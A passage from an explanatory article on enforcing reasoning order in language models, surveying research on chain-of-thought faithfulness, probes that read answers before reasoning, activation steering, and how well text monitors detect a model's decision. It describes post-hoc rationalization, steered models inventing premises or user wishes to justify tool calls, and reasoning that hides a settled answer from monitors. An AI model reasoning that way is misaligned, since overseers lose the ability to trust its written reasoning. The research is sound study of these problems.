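# Enforcing the order of reasoning steps in language models through system design

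## What it means to enforce the order of reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately or first write out steps that lead to an answer. People who rely on these models usually want the steps first, because an answer should rest on the evidence and because a reader can check the steps. The simplest way to get that order is to ask for it in the prompt. Enforcing the order goes further, by building the software around the model so that some things cannot happen before others, whatever the model writes.

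The order of a model's text may not match the order of the computation behind it. A model may write a page weighing the options after its internal state already points to one answer. Early settling occurs when the final answer becomes fixed before the model finishes the written reasoning meant to produce it. Post-hoc reasoning is the text written after that point, which supports the settled answer instead of producing it.

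### Tokens, calls and context

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes all the text so far, runs it through a fixed stack of layers (one "forward pass"), and outputs a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write out as

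p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

In an autoregressive language model, each token can influence only the tokens that come after it, so once the model has written "yes", it can add more text but can't change that word.

A call is one request to a model, and the model sees only the text and images in that request. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". A chat appears to have memory because the surrounding program sends the old messages again. The programmer can therefore control what the model sees in each call. A new call that contains none of the earlier conversation is a fresh context, and a rule in the program that keeps given material out of a given call is an information barrier. However, OpenAI's interface can also store a conversation and feed it into the next request automatically, and some of its models can carry reasoning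 forward from earlier turns. These features can let material past a barrier, so a developer who wants a clean separation has to leave them off.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before or alongside its final answer. The term has been standard since *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models imitate a few worked examples placed in the prompt. In one of the paper's illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrote 27 when prompted for just the answer, but with worked examples in the prompt it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Later reasoning models don't need examples because their developers train them to write a long chain of thought before they reply, which is often hidden from the user.

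### The same distribution, factored two ways

Let q be the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. If a model reasons first, it draws r from p(r|q) and then a from p(a|q,r). If it answers first, it draws a from p(a|q) and then r from p(r|q,a). In theory, the two procedures are equivalent because both sample from the same joint distribution, p(r,a|q).

Suppose the question is whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and only two pieces of reasoning are possible, "the road is open" and "the road is closed". Let the four combinations have these probabilities:

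| | Arrives | Does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road open | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Road closed | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the model writes its reasoning first, it writes "open" with probability 0.60 and then "arrives" with probability 0.75, so the pair has probability 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. If it writes its answer first, it writes "arrives" with probability 0.50 and then "open" with probability 0.90, and 0.50 × 0.90 is also 0.45. The other pairs match too. For example, "closed" with "arrives" has probability 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05 when the reasoning comes first and 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 when the answer does. Someone reading thousands of these outputs, with the fields sorted into a table, could not tell which order had produced them. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that, for a true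 probability distribution, every ordering of the tokens gives the same joint probability.

So if order matters, it matters because real models fall short of the ideal, and they do so in two respects.

One reason the order matters is computation. To answer first, a model needs p(a|q) immediately, which is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written, p(a|q) = Σ_r p(r|q) p(a|q,r). For the parcel this is easy (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50). For a competition maths problem, the sum has far too many terms to enumerate, and the model gets only one forward pass before the first token of the answer. A model that reasons first avoids the sum by writing one r and conditioning its answer on it.

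A transformer, the architecture behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can carry out only a fixed number of dependent steps, however long the input. More serial work has to go through a chain of thought, the tokens that the model writes and then reads back. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any such fixed-depth computation can reach. They prove that a transformer cannot exceed this ceiling when its chain is replaced with something unrelated to the chain's content. On the maths benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, whose ceilings are unknown, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 0.52 and 0.82. In principle, longer chains keep adding power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that raising the allowed number of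 steps from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε), for inputs of length n and any ε above zero, strictly enlarges the set of problems a transformer can solve.

When Yu and colleagues told the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give its answer before its reasoning, its accuracy fell by up to 67% in relative terms. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it got only about 23% right.

The effect of answering before reasoning depends on the task. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that answering first helped on an image-grounding task, where the system has to choose among statements about a picture. Moving the answer to the first line changed 39 of 500 predictions by a 7-billion-parameter model; 29 of the changes corrected an error and eight introduced one. The designers wanted to keep the model's reasoning about a wrong option from influencing its choice. When one forward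 pass is enough to identify the answer, reasoning first adds little and can lead the model to a wrong choice.

The other shortfall is that the probability a model learns to assign to a text depends on the order in which it processes the tokens. Luo and colleagues trained 27 small GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers with the tokens running forward, backward or in a scrambled order. The forward models did slightly but consistently better than the backward ones, and the scrambled ones did much worse. Because these were separate models, the differences might come from the training runs rather than from inconsistent probabilities within any one model. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) avoids this problem by using a single model that can fill in text in different orders. Changing only the order in which it scored the same text moved the log-likelihood by up to 0.49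 nats per token, a factor of about 1.6 in the probability of each token. The largest difference involved a deliberately bad order, with the least confident token first, so the effect should be smaller in ordinary use.

For reasoning, the conditional to worry about is p(r|q,a), the reasoning a model writes when it already has an answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write chains of thought for 935 maths problems under two prompts. One prompt showed only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the chains that ended correctly. The two batches differed, with the chains written from the answer tending to state it early and argue toward it. In a model with consistent probabilities the batches should look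 alike, because discarding the wrong chains from the problem-only batch also leaves a sample from p(r|q,a). Further training on the problem-only batch left the same model at 95.1% on MATH-500, while further training on the other batch lowered it to 78.9%.

Most of that loss came from asking the models to argue toward the answer. When the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the loss was about one point. The experiment is therefore more evidence that these models have a separate tendency to justify a given answer, which the wrong prompt can bring out, than a measurement of inconsistency alone.

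### Asking for an order and imposing one

An instruction in a prompt is part of the text a model conditions on, so it shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. *ReasonIF*, a 2025 test of whether reasoning models obey instructions about the reasoning itself, found that many leading models often disobey such instructions even when their final replies look compliant. In one example, a user told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words, and it exceeded the limit but answered correctly.

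Lee and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between asking and withholding. With the correct answer in view and a request to justify it, 47.4% of chains stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. An instruction to derive first and only then state the answer lowered that to 36.0%. Leaving the answer out of the prompt lowered it to 26.6%. The instruction helped, and it got roughly halfway to what the program achieved by keeping the answer out. (The remaining 26.6% is no failure of the barrier: a model can work out an easy answer quickly.)

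A rule in the surrounding program, by contrast, applies regardless of what the model writes. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code offers such rules as hooks, which are commands that the software runs at set points "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". A programmer can use the same idea to build a gate, a check that blocks an action until a condition is met. The guarantee covers only what the program itself can check. Claude Code also has hooks that use a model to judge whether a condition holds, and these are certain to run, but the model's judgment can still be wrong.

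### Written order, access order and action order

Programs can control three different things, and it is easy to credit one with the effects of another.

Written order is the order in which the text appears. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) calls the two basic arrangements explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. A program can impose written order with a template or with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a set format. Access order is the order in which information reaches the model. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) control it by splitting a question into sub-questions and giving the model each one in a separate context, without the original question or any slant in its wording. Action order is the order in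 which the program permits actions. For example, a program can block a diagnosis until the test results are in, or block edits to a file until the agent has opened it.

None of these directly controls when the model settles on an answer. Predict-then-explain comes closest, because the model writes the answer first and the explanation cannot change it. Explain-then-predict has no matching guarantee. The model can use the explanation when it writes the answer, but the forward pass that produces the explanation's first word has already processed the entire question, and nothing stops the model from forming an answer there. Two studies of models that wrote their reasoning first found different timing. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could predict the final answer on most of their tasks from a model's internal activations before it had written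 any reasoning. On search problems, *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that commitment to the final solution built up gradually, with the median first reaching 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the problem size.

Access order is a stronger constraint because an answer cannot rest on a document that the call never received. The model may still settle on an answer as soon as it reads what the call did receive, and if a later call adds evidence, the model may interpret that evidence in light of an earlier draft. Action order constrains what an agent does. An agent that must order three tests before it submits a diagnosis will order them, but it may have settled on the diagnosis at the first line of the case notes. The tests are then at least on record for someone else to read.

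### Early tests of whether the reasoning produces the answer

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found evidence that, on GSM8K problems, a model needs the reasoning steps before the answer. They put the reasoning after the answer to test whether a chain of thought only helps the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case its position should not matter. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. It was no better when they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, which gave the model extra tokens without content.

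The following year, Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can precede an answer and still misrepresent what produced it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, in which the examples in the prompt were biased toward a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the examples. They lacked faithfulness, the usual term for the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

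Lanham and colleagues then looked for the same failure in ordinary questions without a trap. They wrote that reasoning coming before the answer "does not imply" that it causes the answer, so they interfered with the reasoning to see what happened. They ran a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut off each chain of reasoning after every sentence and asked for the answer each time. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

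How often the chain changed the final answer varied widely by task. It did so less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Reasoning also helped most on AQuA, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest science set the model scored 96% with or without it. These results loosely fit the idea of a ceiling, where a model that can answer in one pass has little use for its own chain. However, answers on the logic test LogiQA depended on the chain more than on any task except AQuA, and accuracy rose by only one point, so answers can depend on reasoning that barely improves accuracy.

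Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important, but that advice is hard to follow when the answer also needs to be right. They acknowledged that the main weakness of their method is that tests of this kind compare outputs, and they had no separate view of the model's internal process to check the written reasoning against.

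## Answers that can be read before the reasoning begins

Researchers can examine the activations of an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a token. If the model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, its activations should contain some trace of that answer. Cox and colleagues looked for this trace at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word.

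### A probe at the last token of the prompt

Cox and colleagues tested five small chat models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. The models were Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. In Anachronisms, the model judges whether a sentence mixes up historical periods, such as one in which a man talks into an iPhone at Iwo Jima. In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in Social Chemistry, whether an action is appropriate. In Logical Deduction, it gets clues about something like the order of three books on a shelf and judges whether a statement fits them. Every prompt included four worked examples and a request to reason before answering, and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took their reading at that final colon.

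Their probe is very simple. They ran each model on 500 training questions per task, sorted the questions by the answer the model eventually gave, and averaged the activations at the colon within each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w. The score s of a new question depends on how closely its own activation, x, points in that direction:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

s = cos(x, w)

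A higher score predicts a yes. The answers were randomly assigned to (A) and (B), so the probe had to detect the answer's content rather than its letter.

They tested the probe on 500 new questions and reported its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that a random question the model went on to answer yes has a higher score than a random question it went on to answer no. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0. On three of the tasks the AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00, depending on the model. On Logical Deduction it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

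Cox and colleagues then altered the written reasoning in two ways, using 50 correctly answered questions for each combination of model and task. In the removal test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model answer immediately. In the substitution test, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's own reasoning, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, so that the reasoning implied the wrong answer without stating it.

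| Task | AUC before reasoning | Average accuracy gain from reasoning, in points | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

(The ranges run across the five models.)

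Cox and colleagues point out that the answer is harder to read in advance on tasks where reasoning helps more, as you would expect if the model works out the harder answers as it writes. But the pattern is loose. Reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding as on Logical Deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to read. Within Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (its accuracy rose from 65% to 90%) and also had the highest AUC. So a probe can sometimes predict the final answer even when the model needs the reasoning to reach it.

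Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairings. Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%. The dots themselves may have disrupted Gemma's answers, since it scored 78% on the same task when the prompt asked for a bare answer.

Removing the reasoning can show that the model could have answered without it. Cox and colleagues also treat removal as the direct test of whether the answer came before the reasoning, but it can't establish that, because the model gets another forward pass after the dots, in which it can work out the answer from the question. On Logical Deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers after removal, although the probe at the colon had an AUC of only 0.69. Evidence that the answer was there at the start has to come from the probe.

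Misleading reasoning can change an answer even when that answer is readable before the reasoning begins. On Anachronisms, the answer was almost perfectly readable at the colon and hardly ever depended on the reasoning being there, yet substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers in every model. When dots replace the reasoning, the model has only the question to work from, which is enough. When a misleading argument replaces it, the model also has text that supports a different answer, and it often follows that text. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that it stands unless something overturns it. In ordinary use little does, because the model writes its own reasoning from the same activations that already lean toward the answer.

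### Steering the answer

An answer can be readable in the activations without having any effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Cox and colleagues used steering. At the layer where the probe worked best, they added a multiple of w to the activation at every token t after the prompt:

x̃(t) = x(t) + α · w

A positive α pushes toward yes and a negative one toward no. On questions it had answered correctly, the model was pushed toward the wrong answer, with the strength raised in steps up to 20.

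Steering strongly enough in any direction can break a model, and a broken model that guesses between two options will change its answer about half the time. To control for this, the researchers also steered along random directions orthogonal to w and of the same length, drawing a new one for each question. Random steering changed some answers, and at high strengths the rate levelled off at around 50%. Steering along w changed more. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random steering had less effect on those models. The effect is hard to summarize in one number because many runs ended early when the output became unreadable. An earlier abstract of the work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, said that steering flipped answers in over 50% of cases, and the later version says only that it "often" does.

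When the steered models reached wrong answers, they sometimes invented a premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. On one sports question, a model steered toward yes wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and argued from there. Sometimes the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them, which Cox and colleagues call non-entailment. For example, one model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

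Cox and colleagues use these failures to argue that w represents an answer. Confabulation, where the model invents premises that support the conclusion, suggests that it can still reason and has a conclusion to reason toward. Non-entailment suggests that the answer can change without the written argument changing first. But when they had GPT-5-mini sort the outputs, it labelled only 47 of a random sample of 200 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It put 108 in a third class, where the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow from them either. This class grew as the steering got stronger, and it looks more like the result of damage to the model than of reasoning toward a fixed answer.

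The steering also stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have directly pushed the model toward the answer word. That alone would produce non-entailment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer, which they have not tried. The experiment so far shows that w affects the answer, but not that the state at the colon determines it.

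They also checked which words in the model's vocabulary w points toward. These included "impossible" for Anachronisms, and "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" for Social Chemistry. The probe may therefore be detecting a judgement of the sentence in the question, which is all the answer requires on these tasks.

Cox and colleagues found weaker results in the one reasoning model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 on Anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks, and even on Anachronisms, steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text, because their training rewards text that leads to correct answers.

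### Decisions to call a tool

That explanation is less convincing because two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, gave much stronger results in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026). The models had to decide whether to call a tool (an outside function such as a weather lookup) or reply without one. Just before the first word of reasoning, a linear probe predicted the eventual choice with an AUC above 0.90 on both of the paper's benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark.

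They built a steering direction in the same way as Cox and colleagues, from the difference between average activations, and tested it on 100 new requests in each direction. Across models and benchmarks, steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, the figures were:

| Model and benchmark | Call changed to no call | No call changed to call |
|---|---|---|
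| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it changed no decisions at all.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that the tool cannot play music and says so. With steering toward a tool call, it makes the same observation but then decides that the user must want the volume changed, and sets it to 100. Two other models judged the When2Call cases where steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into a call, and they agreed on how to classify 58 of them. In 53 of those, as in this example, Qwen3-4B had invented a fact, a default value or a user's wish to justify the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and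 then dismissed it on weak grounds.

On When2Call, the strongest steering toward a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off, even though reasoning might be expected to help the model notice that something had gone wrong. The steering acts on every token, so a longer chain may just receive more of it. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about reasoning itself, and it is again hard to tell an early decision from the effect of steering throughout.

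So GPT-OSS 20B may be unusual, or the technique may not suit it. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read its tool decisions early too, but left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this architecture needed a different method. The failure to steer it is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models in general decide later.

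### Readable is not the same as decided

Some of what a probe detects may already be in the wording of the question. In When2Call, for instance, some requests come with no tools, so the prompt is enough to guess that the model won't call one. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone would show how much the activations add.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, ran that check on Qwen3-8B, which had to read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe reached an AUC of 0.66 and the text-only classifier reached 0.63, so the activations added almost no information beyond the text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.98. When they trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 before the model wrote anything, against 0.62 for the text-only classifier. On longer, more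 realistic conversations, the reasoning version did show a modest early signal. Even so, this small reasoning model's two-way choice mostly wasn't settled before it reasoned.

Probes can also read a fact that the model does not act on. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool, meaning that it fails the task without one. The probes could predict this before generation in six models with up to 70 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.96. Yet the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could solve alone. Cox and Esakkiraja trained their probes on what the models went on to do, which is closer to a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) raise the further objection that a probe may be reading the word the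 model is about to write.

Another method, which needs no probes, is to run the same prompt many times. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from four reasoning models, testing behaviours such as refusing a request or siding with a user who is in the wrong. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome. The researchers regard the remaining prompts as decided, in effect, before the reasoning starts, but consistent outcomes don't quite show this. A model that adds up a column of figures correctly ten times may still need its working to do so. The prompts with mixed outcomes are better evidence, because there the text clearly affects the outcome. With one prompt, a response that opened with "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance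 of ending in compliance, compared with 40% for one that opened with "Alright, so I need to".

### What an instruction to think first can change

Telling a model to think first controls only the order in which it writes. The prompts in Cox's experiment gave this instruction, and the models wrote their reasoning before their answers. But on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, a probe could read the answer at the end of the instruction, before the model had written any reasoning, and the reasoning added almost nothing to average accuracy.

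Settling on an answer early does the most harm when the answer is wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Under five different system prompts, the model recommended walking in 85–100% of samples, whether its reasoning mode was on or off. The rate was 100% under a prompt that required a structured answer with a slot labelled "Action". Reasoning occasionally helped, since nine of the ten correct answers came with the reasoning mode on. This is one question put to one small model, but the failure is easy to recognise. The reasoning that Jo examined closely covered walking speed and the weather, and came close only once to the fact that the car had to be there, without following it up.

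Models told to think step by step were also swayed by planted hints. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an expert's opinion, and the models often switched to the option it suggested. A probe applied before the reasoning began predicted these switches about as well as a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the whole chain of thought.

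Asking a model to reason first can even lower its accuracy when it has tools. Sun and colleagues told models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting. This cut some unnecessary calls on easy tasks, but it also suppressed necessary calls on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83% to 48%, largely because it described the call it was going to make and then never made a valid one. They got better results when the surrounding program used the probe to read the model's activations and wrote the opening sentence of the response itself, stating whether the task needed a tool. The model then continued from that sentence. This removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

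### Larger models and questions with more than two answers

A yes-or-no format makes early answers easier to detect, because a slight lean one way is enough for a good score, but the format cannot be the whole explanation. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) included yes-or-no tasks that require step-by-step work, such as deciding whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a long sequence. At the start of the reasoning, their probes did no better than chance on these tasks, both in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks. They did find a rough early signal on simpler tasks.

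Answers can also be readable early when there are many possible answers. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B has to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands. "Canberra" is already the top reading at the question mark, well before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which tests choices among many tools, steering switched the model to a different chosen tool in 56–78% of test pairs across eight models. Whether one forward pass can reach the answer seems to matter more than how many possible answers there are. None of these experiments covers a long answer, such as a diagnosis with its reasons or a legal opinion, where some parts could settle early and others late.

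The effect of model size is harder to judge. Cox's largest chat model has 9 billion parameters, and Esakkiraja steered nothing larger. Within each of Cox's model families, the largest model's answers were at least as readable as the smallest's on every task, which hints that early settling becomes more common as models grow. That would make sense, since larger models can do more without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning. It estimates that GPT-5.5 can answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take a person about three minutes, and that this length of time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The GPT-OSS results hint that training for long reasoning may have the opposite effect to size. Outsiders cannot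 run Cox's probe on GPT-5.5 to find out, because OpenAI does not release its weights. Redwood Research suggests that AI companies track how much their own models can do without written reasoning.

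## Answers that settle partway through, and what a monitor sees

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies. If its answer isn't fixed when it starts writing, the answer becomes fixed partway through, and any reasoning after that point is post-hoc. Researchers look for that point by reading the model's activations throughout the chain of thought, or by interrupting the model and asking for its answer. Some also compare their findings with what a monitor can tell from the text. A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's written reasoning to judge what it is doing, so it can notice a decision only if the text reveals it.

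### Probe, forced answer and monitor

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice while it is still reasoning. The study used two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

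The first method was a probe. A linear probe on a single token, the kind that works at the end of a prompt, was right only 32% of the time across the whole chain of thought, when guessing gives about 25%. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which pools all the tokens so far:

z = W_v H · softmax(W_q H)

H holds the activations of every token up to the current one. W_q gives each token a relevance score, and the softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one. W_v turns the weighted activations into a score for each of the four options. This probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual choice on MMLU with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning.

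To get the forced answer, they cut the reasoning off at some step, added text that closes the reasoning and opens the answer, and recorded which option the model rated most likely. They gave the same partial reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acted as the monitor. They told it to infer which option the other model was heading for rather than solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning toward any option.

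On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. To measure this contrast, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and averaged the difference between the slopes. If the text reveals the answer as the model works it out, the curves for the probe and the monitor rise together and the difference is close to zero. If the model has the answer from the start, the probe's curve stays flat while the monitor's rises.

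| Difference in slope, probe against monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the hard questions, the gap nearly closed for DeepSeek-R1 but only halved for GPT-OSS. Forced answers showed the same pattern as the probe.

The monitor's instructions account for part of the gap on MMLU. The monitor had to reply "N/A" while the text was still comparing options, whereas a reader who simply answered the exam question would often have named the model's choice immediately. The gap therefore measures how long the text goes without disclosing the choice, rather than how hard the choice is to guess. Disclosure matters when the monitor can't work out for itself what the model will do.

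Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the contrast. On a question about a term from history, the probe gave one option over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe initially favoured the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time, and the final answer was correct.

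### Changes of mind in the text

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". A monitor can learn from this whether the answer is already fixed only if the frequency differs when it is. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In the 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, there were 0.020 of these changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

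Boppana and colleagues conclude that changes of mind in the text reflect real uncertainty. A response with many of them probably came from a model that was unsure, but a single change of mind is weaker evidence, because even the confident responses contained them about half as often as the rest. The researchers also checked whether changes of mind came shortly before or after a shift of 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's changes of mind were twice as common after a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond they were not, and GPT-OSS's tended to come before the shift. Results also varied with the window size. A monitor therefore can't use a particular "wait" to tell when the model's answer changed.

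Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the *Reasoning Theater* researchers work, adds in its summary of the paper that "performative" does not mean deceptive. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text has to be useful to the model but doesn't have to inform a reader.

The same summary reports a test that stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens (the paper's own figure is 80%) and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% and lost no accuracy. So even on questions that need reasoning, about a third of the reasoning came after the probe's prediction was accurate enough to use as the answer.

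### The sentence that fixes the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked how suddenly an answer becomes fixed. They forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning and recorded p(i), the probability the model gave its preferred answer when stopped after sentence i. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that raises this probability the most:

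i* = the i that maximizes p(i) − p(i−1)

Every chain has, by definition, a sentence where the model's confidence jumps most, so what matters is how much larger that jump is than the others. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In most chains, the model went from no firm answer to its final one in a single sentence, and its confidence stayed high afterward.

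The position of that sentence depended mainly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the test. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5. The model therefore needed some of its reasoning on every question, which makes it more striking that it kept writing long after the answer was fixed. The filter also removes the easy questions, which may be why Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a large effect.

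To test whether the text before the boundary determines the answer, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME mathematics competition problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answers unchanged, numbers altered before the boundary | Answers unchanged, numbers altered after it |
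|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more. Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it, but their figures don't quite support that. Altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the correct earlier working was still there. This resembles the earlier finding by Cox and colleagues that misleading text can still change a readable answer.

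Some of the text before the boundary records real alternatives. In many chains, the model was confident in an answer that it later abandoned. On the MATH-500 problems, those chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306).

### How often the answer changes at all

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the same interruptions to count changes of answer. If A(i) is the forced answer after sentence i, and A(0) the answer with no reasoning, the last change comes at

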